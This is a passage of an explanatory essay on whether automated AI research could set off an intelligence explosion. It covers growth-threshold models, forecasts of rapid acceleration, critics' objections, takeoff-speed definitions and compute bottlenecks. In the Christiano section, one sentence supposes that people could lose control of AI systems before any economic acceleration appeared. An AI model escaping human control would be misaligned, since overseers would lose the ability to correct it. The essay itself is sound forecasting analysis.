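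For example, suppose a better AI system could make research 4% more productive, but half of this gain is lost because staff cannot check its results quickly enough. If the next discoveries are harder by enough to reduce productivity by 3%, the reproduction number is 2 divided by 3, or about 0.67. Removing the checking delay would preserve the full 4% gain and raise the number to 1.33. Burtsev's threshold therefore applies to people and AI systems working together as well as to full automation. Under the assumptions of the simpler equation, his number reduces to λ/β, so his work confirms the logic of the threshold but adds no evidence about whether AI research is above or below it.

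Under his model, fast progress doesn't prove that AI is amplifying its own development, although people often infer that it does. More money, researchers or chips can speed up AI progress without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up the gains and the exhaustion of easy discoveries equally. A slow start doesn't prove the opposite either, because a system just above the threshold would at first look like one undergoing an ordinary speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues, whose condition has the same form, estimate that AI research productivity must rise by at least 15% for each one-point gain on a broad capability index to reach the threshold. They estimate that it has risen by about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

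Burtsev also shows that companies could cross the threshold together even if none had crossed it alone. For example, two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, the combined number is 1.1. An estimate based on a single company could miss this.

Crossing the threshold may start only a temporary acceleration. As researchers exhaust a particular approach to AI, further gains become harder until the reproduction number falls back below 1. A new approach could raise it again.

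### The 17-month calculation

To turn the threshold into a forecast, someone has to supply numbers. Chan and colleagues take theirs from Ho and Whitfill, who published *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) through the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated the exponents for three branches of AI: computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. The calculation then has four steps:

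1. Averaging the central estimates for the three branches gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39.
2. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 76%, as long as the last.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, software quality must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
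4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. All nine take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

The table repeats the calculation for lower values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ninth doubling (months) | All nine (months) | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
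| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 0.5 | 17.2 | about 11 times as fast |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.6 | 31.1 | 1.9 times as fast |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.5 | 40.5 | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | 7.9 | 54.5 | about half as fast |

Whether r is above or below 1 matters a great deal in the long run but very little in the first year. The second doubling of software quality would take 4.8 months at an r of 0.9 and 4.2 months at an r of 1.1, a gap that present measures of software quality would probably miss. At 0.9, progress slows gradually. Software quality would still multiply 512-fold in four and a half years, and the pace would take more than 46 years to fall to a tenth of its starting value.

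The 17-month figure is also less certain than r, because it depends on the difference between λ and β, whereas r depends only on their ratio. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39 but nearly doubles the time needed to reach a tenfold pace, to 32 months. There is good reason to consider smaller exponents. A λ of 1.40 means twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, with no loss from duplicated work. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic and say the available data cannot reliably estimate the individual exponents, although they hope the ratio is more reliable.

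The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Ho and Whitfill themselves estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, so efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. If the first doubling takes that long, the 17 months become 29. With the smaller exponents as well, reaching the tenfold pace takes about four and a half years. Chan and colleagues could fairly reply that they use more recent estimates, and that efficiency in running models may be improving faster than efficiency in training them.

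Whatever the starting figures, r cannot stay above 1 forever. If it stayed at 1.39, software quality would become infinite in less than 19 months, a finite-time singularity like the one in Solomonoff's series. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must bring r below 1 first. The tenfold pace requires software quality to rise several hundredfold before r falls below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026. The calculation requires roughly as much further improvement as the field achieved in those seven years, and nobody knows whether that much remains.

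### How many AI researchers a company could run

The 17-month calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate jump when AI systems take over the research. The jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million top human researchers on the computing power it already has, compared with the thousands it employs now.

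The estimate follows a method by Denain, Ho and Sevilla. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. On AI research tasks devised by Wijk and colleagues, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which serves as a stand-in for one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing the tokens per working day to be ten times higher or lower gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

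The figure rests on the assumption that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. They might cost far more if they had to reason for longer to reach that level. The calculation is also based on all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including the part that serves customers. If only a tenth of that capacity went to research, the workforce would be a tenth as large, but still 200,000 researchers at the low end of the range.

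It is much less clear what such a workforce could achieve. Chan and colleagues consider the reverse case, suggesting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked a tenth as fast. This is a good reason to think that research labour matters at present numbers. It is weaker evidence about a workforce a thousand times larger, in which most of the useful tasks may already have someone working on them.

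The growth equation gives implausible results for very large increases in the workforce. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase would raise the pace of progress nearly 16,000-fold, and software quality would first double in about 12 minutes, too little time to test even one improvement. The equation fails, as Ho and Whitfill point out, because it sets no limit on how much research people or machines can do in parallel. They note that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and experiments take time to run. Ord criticises another of the equation's assumptions, that every improvement feeds back into research immediately, with no generation time.

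Economists tested the equation on economies where research and productivity grew by a few per cent a year. The economist Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has proposed an alternative in which current software quality limits how much a larger workforce can add. His alternative avoids the absurd 12-minute doubling, but Ho and Whitfill point out that its parameters are harder to estimate.

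### Forethought's models

Several of the models in this debate come from researchers at Forethought, including Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the 17-month calculation. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked whether automating AI research would cause a software-driven explosion. Cunningham and colleagues cite their estimates, among others, for the finding that better algorithms do not by themselves make the next ones arrive faster. Any acceleration would have to come from the additional research that better AI systems do.

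Davidson and Tom Houlden went on to model the size and speed of the explosion. This is harder than finding out whether r is above 1, because the answer also depends on how much automation initially speeds up research and how much a larger workforce achieves when everyone works at once. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, objected that half the inputs to one of its central estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees, and saw no justification for the figure on parallel work. The commenter accepted that rough guesses can be useful, but worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

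That is a fair warning about any forecast of this type. A model can show what follows from a set of guesses and which guess matters most, but running it thousands of times does not make the guesses better informed. The objection is weaker against the threshold itself, which follows algebraically from the equation and does not depend on a survey.

In a 2026 paper on innovation networks, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues extended the analysis to research on both software and hardware. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson's group found that automating both fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resisted automation. This process includes hardware, so it is broader and probably slower than the software loop alone.

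### Estimating r from published papers

Estimating r directly would require a record of how much research went into AI software each year and how much the software improved. Nobody outside the AI companies has such a record, so Ho and Whitfill used substitute measures.

They measured research input by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. For language models, they counted papers labelled as both natural language processing and deep learning. Chan and colleagues, however, describe the measure as a count of the papers' authors. They measured results using existing estimates of how fast training efficiency had improved. If it took two doublings of the yearly number of papers to improve a system's efficiency eightfold (three doublings), r would be about 1.5.

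The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is much larger than this range suggests. The 90% credible intervals, each of which has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the model is right, are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and, for language models, 1.07 to 3.21. The first two intervals include values below 1, so the data for those two branches are compatible with progress that fades.

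The intervals are wide because there is little data. For each branch, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, with no year-by-year record, so they had to assume a constant pace. They think the evidence for this assumption is weak, and suspect that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Computer chess has better data, because programs have had Elo ratings for decades, but chess programs are a poor proxy for the systems that do AI research.

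Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on one company. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and labour the remaining third. Weighted in this way, the company's research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while the efficiency of language models grew 3-fold. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives:

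r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This falls just below the threshold, whereas all three paper-based central estimates fall above it. Disagreement about how fast algorithms have been improving is enough to move the estimate across the threshold. If efficiency had doubled every 4.5 months over the same period, as in the 17-month calculation, the formula would give an r of 1.6.

### What the estimates leave out

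Counting papers can make the estimate of r too high or too low, because language models depend on ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of them, uses residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research. A count limited to language model papers leaves out the people who did that research, but a broader count includes thousands of papers that had no effect on language models. Since r depends only on growth, leaving researchers out would not change it if their number grew at the same rate as the number counted.

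The OpenAI measure has a more predictable error. It leaves out academic research, whose staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than the company's. Including academia would lower the measured growth of research input, so the same software progress would imply a higher r. The correction might be small, since ideas from universities may often fail at the scale of the largest models.

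Most estimates of results are also incomplete, because they cover only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They leave out improvements from post-training, the further training that follows, and from the software that lets a model use tools. Much recent progress has come from these sources, so counting it would raise the measured rate of improvement and therefore r.

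A deeper problem is that the equation treats a gain in intelligence as a gain in efficiency, as if better AI were just more AI. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. Chan and colleagues make the same point about people, suggesting that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, a more capable system adds more to research than the assumption E = kA allows, and the true r is higher. Yudkowsky's remark about chimpanzees and physicists would then describe a real shortcoming of the economic models.

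The correction could also lower r. If software quality meant intelligence instead of efficiency, the same research effort might turn out to have produced much slower growth in quality. Nobody has good data on how many average researchers a researcher twice as clever would replace. Another problem is that the step from A to E is exact for the efficiency of running models, but the published estimates of r use the efficiency of training them, which may have different returns.

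The bias most damaging to the case for an explosion comes from the rapid growth in computing power over the years that the data cover. Researchers may have made some of the progress that the estimates credit to them only because they had more chips each year. The transformer, for instance, brings larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and test. A software-driven explosion would happen without such growth in computing power, so its r would be lower than the historical estimate.

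How much lower depends partly on what the count of papers measures. In their technical appendix, Ho and Whitfill treat it as a measure of labour and computing power combined, which is reasonable, since researchers used both to produce the papers. Chan and colleagues put the resulting exponents into an equation whose only input is labour. They say they ignore limits on computing power for simplicity, and warn that past growth in computing power biases r upward, but their 17-month figure does not correct for this bias.

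Ho and Whitfill suggest a correction. If labour has a third of the weight in research and the stock of chips is fixed, a growing workforce brings only a third of the returns. The central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and even the top of the language-model interval, at 1.07, is barely above the threshold. With this correction, the calculation that gave a tenfold acceleration in 17 months gives a slowdown, in which each doubling takes 46% longer than the last and the ninth takes more than seven years. The correction is rough because it assumes a fixed exchange rate between researchers and experiments. The penalty would be smaller if AI researchers learned to get the same information from much smaller experiments, and larger if progress required experiments near the size of the largest training runs.

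## The case against an explosion

The estimates of r are too uncertain to settle whether an explosion would happen, and critics mostly argue on broader grounds, though they dispute different claims. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could outrun the rest of the world, while the AI researcher François Chollet doubts that self-improvement accelerates at all. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that proponents have not supplied the evidence their claim needs. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take self-improving AI seriously but expect the world to change slowly anyway. Paul Christiano, sometimes listed as a sceptic, expects a very fast takeoff and disputes only that it would come without warning.

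### Whether one project could outrun the rest

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in 2008, Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that help to improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. People have always used tools to make better tools, but such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy.

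The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, an American computing pioneer. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and he then led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals their first mouse, along with video conferencing and hypertext, the linked text later used on the web. Engelbart had chosen to work with computers, the most powerful invention of his century, and understood their uses long before most people did. Yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

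Hanson argued that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AI is like other tools, a project that closes itself off loses most of the insights it needs. He also argued that the best competitor's lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and small when competitors can copy each other, share standards or buy from each other. He thought information leaked much more easily by the time of farming and industry than in earlier transitions, which made a single runaway winner less likely.

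Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team had better computers but the same brains. He saw a similar limit in evolution, which reshaped animals but very rarely changed how evolution itself works. He thought an AI system that could rewrite every level of itself would not have this limit. For a milder invention, he was willing to reason much as Hanson did. If the next major invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would start doubling about every seven years.

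Hanson objected that this theory was new and untested, and he checked it against history. If changes in how people think matter most, writing should have brought about farming, and scientific thinking should have brought about industry. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. These are good objections to Yudkowsky's reading of history, but they weaken his claim about AI less, because neither writing nor science changed the brain, and so their history doesn't show what happens when a designer redesigns itself.

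Developments since 2008 partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Language models come from general learning methods rather than thousands of hand-built tools, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general ability. But they learn from text that millions of people wrote, which is the accumulated content Hanson had in mind. One company can now absorb much of what people have written over centuries in a single training run, which weakens the argument that a closed project must fall behind. Ideas still leak between companies, though, and in Burtsev's model two companies could cross the threshold together even if neither would cross it alone.

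Hanson's argument is therefore mainly about who would benefit from an acceleration, and it gives little reason to doubt that one would occur. He himself extended the pattern of past jumps in growth to forecast a world economy that doubles about once a month, which would make it some 4,000 times as large after a year.

### Whether intelligence can outgrow its surroundings

Chollet, who created Keras, popular software for building neural networks, made a more sweeping case in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. His summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, starts from the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation, and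 that the environment is what currently limits it. On this view, improving the brain without changing its surroundings would do little to increase intelligence.

In support of this, Chollet observes that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than its own (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He also points to systems that already improve themselves, such as science. Each discovery helps scientists make others, yet exponentially growing effort has produced only steady progress, partly because larger groups are harder to coordinate. He makes a similar point about computers, which are vastly faster than in 1992 but, in his opinion, only incrementally more useful.

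Chollet's observation that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than its own is weak evidence against an explosion. Almost none of those people tried to build a mind, and before the 1940s none of them had an electronic computer. His claim is also about one brain working alone for one lifetime, and no single brain has designed an airliner from scratch either. Nobody proposes to develop AI that way. An AI company could run thousands of copies of its best system, each starting with the whole field's code and papers.

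Yudkowsky responded to the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), but he had already addressed the point about civilisation in his debate with Hanson. He argued that people take the brain for granted because it "hums away invisibly in the background". Knowledge and tools multiply what a mind can do only if the mind can use them. Chimpanzees, for example, could not follow advice to test their ideas by experiment.

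Chollet could accept all this and still hold that surroundings are the tighter limit for people today. That is plausible for medicine, where a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea works, but less so for AI research, because much of a researcher's environment there is code and computers that an AI system can use directly.

Chollet's comparison with science is more serious, but it depends on what "steady progress" means. Thorstad cites an estimate that the research needed to keep computer chips improving on schedule grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or about four doublings of effort for some 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. This is steady progress from exponentially growing effort, as Chollet describes, but it also implies an r of about 5. Better chips did not supply more researchers, so progress did not accelerate.

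If a field gained only a fixed amount each decade while the effort put into it grew exponentially, r would fall towards zero and Chollet would be right. Nobody has a measure of science as a whole that could show which description fits it better.

In later work on measuring intelligence, Chollet proposed in 2019 to define it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. The definition is relative to a range of tasks, which fits his view that no intelligence is fully general. He also remains unimpressed by automation. The journalist Derek Thompson quotes him as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and cannot do any job from 2022 from end to end. These remarks are about present systems, so they bear more on when an explosion could start than on whether one is possible.

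In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) gives a more recent version of the argument that a mind can't improve in isolation. A swarm of AI agents usually consists of many instances of one trained model, so the agents tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio compares the result to a microphone picking up sound from its own loudspeaker. He adds that much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. For other kinds of work, training needs a signal that can replace human judgement.

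This is a good objection to a sealed loop, but an AI company doesn't have to seal the loop. Experiments give results that the model did not write, and a company can train several different models if one keeps repeating itself. A program can also check whether a new training method is faster. Such improvements could compound even if the agents remained poor at choosing research questions, though it is uncertain how far they could go without better questions.

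### How much evidence the growth claim needs

Thorstad disputes a very strong claim, which he calls the singularity hypothesis, that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so its defenders need to give many excellent reasons for it, and that they have given few. He doesn't claim that it is physically impossible. He called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper, but "undersupported" in the version that appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, which is a milder and more defensible charge.

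He warns against assuming that a trend will continue. World population growth accelerated through much of the twentieth century, and a famous model from 1960 projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and United Nations projections from 2019 have the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Even if AI progress is accelerating now, it may stop accelerating before intelligence has grown a thousandfold.

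Good asserted without argument that an explosion would follow from his premises, so Thorstad concentrates on the two philosophers who tried to justify the growth. He points out that Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person is a single observation from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

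Bostrom gave more detail, but Thorstad finds that it proves little. A system would improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, for instance, but humanity already has that library and is not superintelligent. The idea that one missing insight could produce superintelligence restates the hope without supporting it. Bostrom's model of runaway growth also needs recalcitrance to fall as intelligence rises. To justify this, he supposed that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the eighteenfold rise in chip research shows that effort was far from constant.

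These criticisms are general, and nothing that has happened in AI since then weakens them. They show that the philosophical arguments do not establish an explosion, though they can't rule one out. How strong the evidence for an explosion must be depends largely on how improbable one was to begin with. Thorstad judges this by the history of growth, in which sustained acceleration is rare. A proponent can answer that this history is a poor sample because no earlier technology did the research that improved it. Neither starting point is unreasonable, and the difference between them explains much of the disagreement about the evidence required.

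Thorstad also argues that research in general becomes less productive as the easier discoveries are made. He compares it to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He observes that the difficulty lies in the problem, so replacing human researchers with AI would not remove it. He is right, but total research output can still grow if the number of researchers rises fast enough.

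The same is true of bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become infinitely fast and the remaining tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. This limit would rule out the growth Thorstad has in mind but still allow AI research to approach the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, so an intelligence explosion could occur even if the singularity hypothesis is false. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.

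A comment on an older forum essay, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, suggests a mathematical limit on self-improvement. Designing circuit boards and managing computer memory both involve NP-complete problems, for which every known exact method can take enormously longer as the problem grows. If no shortcut exists, even a very clever designer might soon run into diminishing returns. The commenter also gives the main reason to doubt this argument: the theory describes the hardest cases, and those engineers meet in practice may be much easier.

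Thorstad's remaining arguments depend more on facts about AI, and some of those facts have changed. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, he adds, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that showed consistent exponential growth, and wrote that nobody had offered a plausible one.

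METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, now has such a measure. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. Scientific American reports that this figure rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to two hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. By May 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably.

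Task length is the kind of measure Thorstad asked for, but its growth doesn't refute his argument. A model that can handle tasks twice as long is not obviously twice as intelligent, and companies achieved the growth by using rapidly increasing amounts of money and computing power.

His evidence from games has a different problem. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

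Thorstad also expected physical limits to end the steady shrinking of transistors. This matters less now that the main scenario is a software-driven explosion, which doesn't need better chips. He said algorithms might already be close to the best achievable, but the gains in training efficiency since GPT-2 suggest that language models still had plenty of room to improve in 2019.

Later progress has often undermined arguments that rely on what AI cannot yet do. One question in the forum essay was why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone. DeepMind's AlphaZero did so in 2017.

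### From capability to power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change the world, and that intelligence does not automatically bring it. People gain power from a technology by deploying it, finding out what goes wrong and reorganising their work, which takes time however intelligent the technology is. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so calling AI normal leaves room for it to have large effects.

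Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?*, his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. He described four stages: better models, products that use them, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work, which is the slowest. When electricity arrived, factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and changed nothing else, which did not work. They took about 40 years to learn that electric power could go wherever a factory needed it, so they could arrange the building around an assembly line. Narayanan expects AI to need a similar reorganisation over decades, and thinks it has barely begun even in software engineering.

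As part of his evidence, his team tested the reliability of models released over roughly two years, checking whether they gave consistent results, coped with small changes and recognised their own failures. Accuracy rose dramatically over this period, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Two systems can both score 70% on an ordinary test, but one that always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, while one with a 30% chance of failing at any task is much harder to put to work.

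In the keynote, Narayanan called recursive self-improvement achievable in the laboratory but objected to treating superintelligence as a near-automatic result. In earlier remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he said that recursive self-improvement would be no exception to slow adoption. A company might claim self-improvement because its model suggests small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan regards this as a glorified version of the automatic tuning researchers have used for years. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He expects machines to do well at improving speed and efficiency, which are easy to check, and much less well at creative work, which nobody yet knows how to test.

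He also argues that factors outside any computer limit progress on many problems. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Because weather is chaotic, no intelligence could forecast it precisely a year ahead. These examples are persuasive about cures and forecasts, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a superintelligent machine would transform every part of life within weeks.

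Arguments from slow adoption are much less persuasive about AI research. Electricity spread slowly through factories partly because the people who generated it did not run the factories. An AI company makes and uses the technology itself, so it doesn't have to wait for customers or an outside industry to reorganise. Slow adoption elsewhere could still reduce the revenue that pays for research, but it does not stop the company from using AI to improve AI.

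Narayanan also concedes a good deal in his view of efficiency, because greater efficiency alone feeds the loop in the economic model. He and the economists disagree mainly about whether many more AI researchers would find new ideas or only tune old ones. His framework cannot settle this, because he recommends it only "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement changes the pattern.

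Narayanan ends the keynote with the more hopeful argument that people have become far more capable than their ancestors through learning and tools, and that AI is another tool. He describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone, and believes people can win it with the right policies. This is as much a goal as a forecast, because he gives reasons to want people to stay ahead but no measurements showing that they would if AI research sped up tenfold.

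### A fast takeoff that arrives gradually

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about the path to very powerful AI. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, somebody will build a slightly less capable one, and people will already be using it for valuable work. The effects should therefore show up in the economy before the most dramatic changes.

Christiano needed a clearer definition of takeoff speed to make this testable. Bostrom had called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, notes that such definitions usually leave it unclear when a takeoff has happened. Christiano proposed using world output, the total value of everything people and machines produce. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.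 Similarly, output should double over eight years before it doubles over two.

"Slow takeoff", in Christiano's sense, is a misleading term. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double, so even a four-year doubling would be a drastic change. A slow takeoff could also include an intelligence explosion, if the economy had already sped up enough before the first one-year doubling.

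A comment under the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* explains how the test works when AI can substitute perfectly for human labour. Total output is then human output plus AI output, and the result depends on how fast AI output grows. The table shows two illustrative cases in which human output starts at 100 and grows by 3% a year.

| Year | Human output | AI output, tripling yearly | Total | AI output, rising tenfold yearly | Total |
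|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 0.01 | 103 |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 0.1 | 106 |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 1.4 | 111 |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 14 | 126 |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 137 | 253 |

Whether AI output triples or rises tenfold every year, total output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. With tripling, the total has already more than doubled over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. With tenfold growth, the total has grown by only 26% over those four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The dividing line is slightly more than tripling each year.

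Christiano's view has some historical support. AI Impacts looked for earlier periods in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The likely cases it found happened thousands of years ago, such as between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC. But estimates of output that far back are largely guesswork, and no past economy included machines that could do research.

The test's main weakness is that it measures the use of AI, while Christiano's reasoning starts from its capability. If Narayanan is right that businesses need decades to reorganise, AI systems could improve smoothly for years while world output hardly moved. The economy might then double in a year only after far more capable systems had arrived, and the takeoff would count as fast under the test even though the technology had improved gradually. People could also lose control of AI systems before any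 acceleration appeared in economic statistics.

Even a takeoff that passed the test might come with little early warning. In the tripling example, total output grows by 6% in the first year, 11% in the second, 24% in the third and 53% in the fourth, then doubles in the fifth. After the first year, an economist would see a strong boom and have about three years before the first one-year doubling began.

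## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop the loop

Ho and Whitfill's correction for a fixed stock of chips turned an acceleration into a slowdown. Whether the correction is right depends on how easily AI researchers could make up for missing experiments.

### Why more researchers need more chips

Researchers usually test an idea for improving a model by training one model with the change and one without it. An AI company therefore needs computing power for its experiments as well as for the final training run that produces a model. Once AI systems do the research, the company also needs computing power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues treat each of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models only the computing power that runs the AI researchers. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations,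 but he warns that his model does not cover a shortage of computing power for experiments.

That shortage could be severe. Denain and Wu estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of models it released. If 2 million AI researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' estimate for one company, shared the other $4.5 billion, each would have $2,250 a year. At $2 an hour, that would rent one high-end chip for about three hours a day. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 such chips for three to five and a half months.

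The same $4.5 billion would have paid to repeat all of that year's final runs nine times. Millions of AI researchers could therefore run many tiny experiments or a few enormous ones.

### How far labour can replace experiments

Extra researchers could partly make up for scarce experiments by thinking longer before each one, choosing more promising ideas or learning more from the results. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-conscious company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and those with a σ below 1 are complements. A standard formula connects σ to output:

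Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, L is research labour and K is computing power for experiments, each set at 1 today. The halves give labour and computing power equal weight.

Suppose labour grows a hundredfold while computing power stays at 1. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and output is (½ × 10 + ½)², or about 30. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and output is 1 ÷ (½ × 0.01 + ½), or about 1.98. Adding still more researchers in the second case only shrinks the 0.01 towards zero, so output can never exceed 2. The table extends the calculation, with research output multiplied by the amounts shown. (At a σ of exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K.)

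| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research output, but the ceiling can be high. The row for 0.83 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, a value Davidson examines in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He calculates that, at that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. But the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if computing power has two-thirds of the weight instead of half.

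A shortage of chips could prevent self-sustaining acceleration and still allow a brief leap in software quality. Suppose, for simplicity, that λ and β are both 1, and that software quality doubles every 4.5 months today. With unlimited AI labour and a ceiling of 32, software quality would rise 32-fold in about six months, compared with almost two years at today's pace. By then discoveries would be so much harder that progress would have slowed to today's pace, and it would keep slowing. With a ceiling of 2, software quality would double only once before progress slowed to today's pace, and that doubling would take a little over three months instead of 4.5.

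### What four AI companies bought

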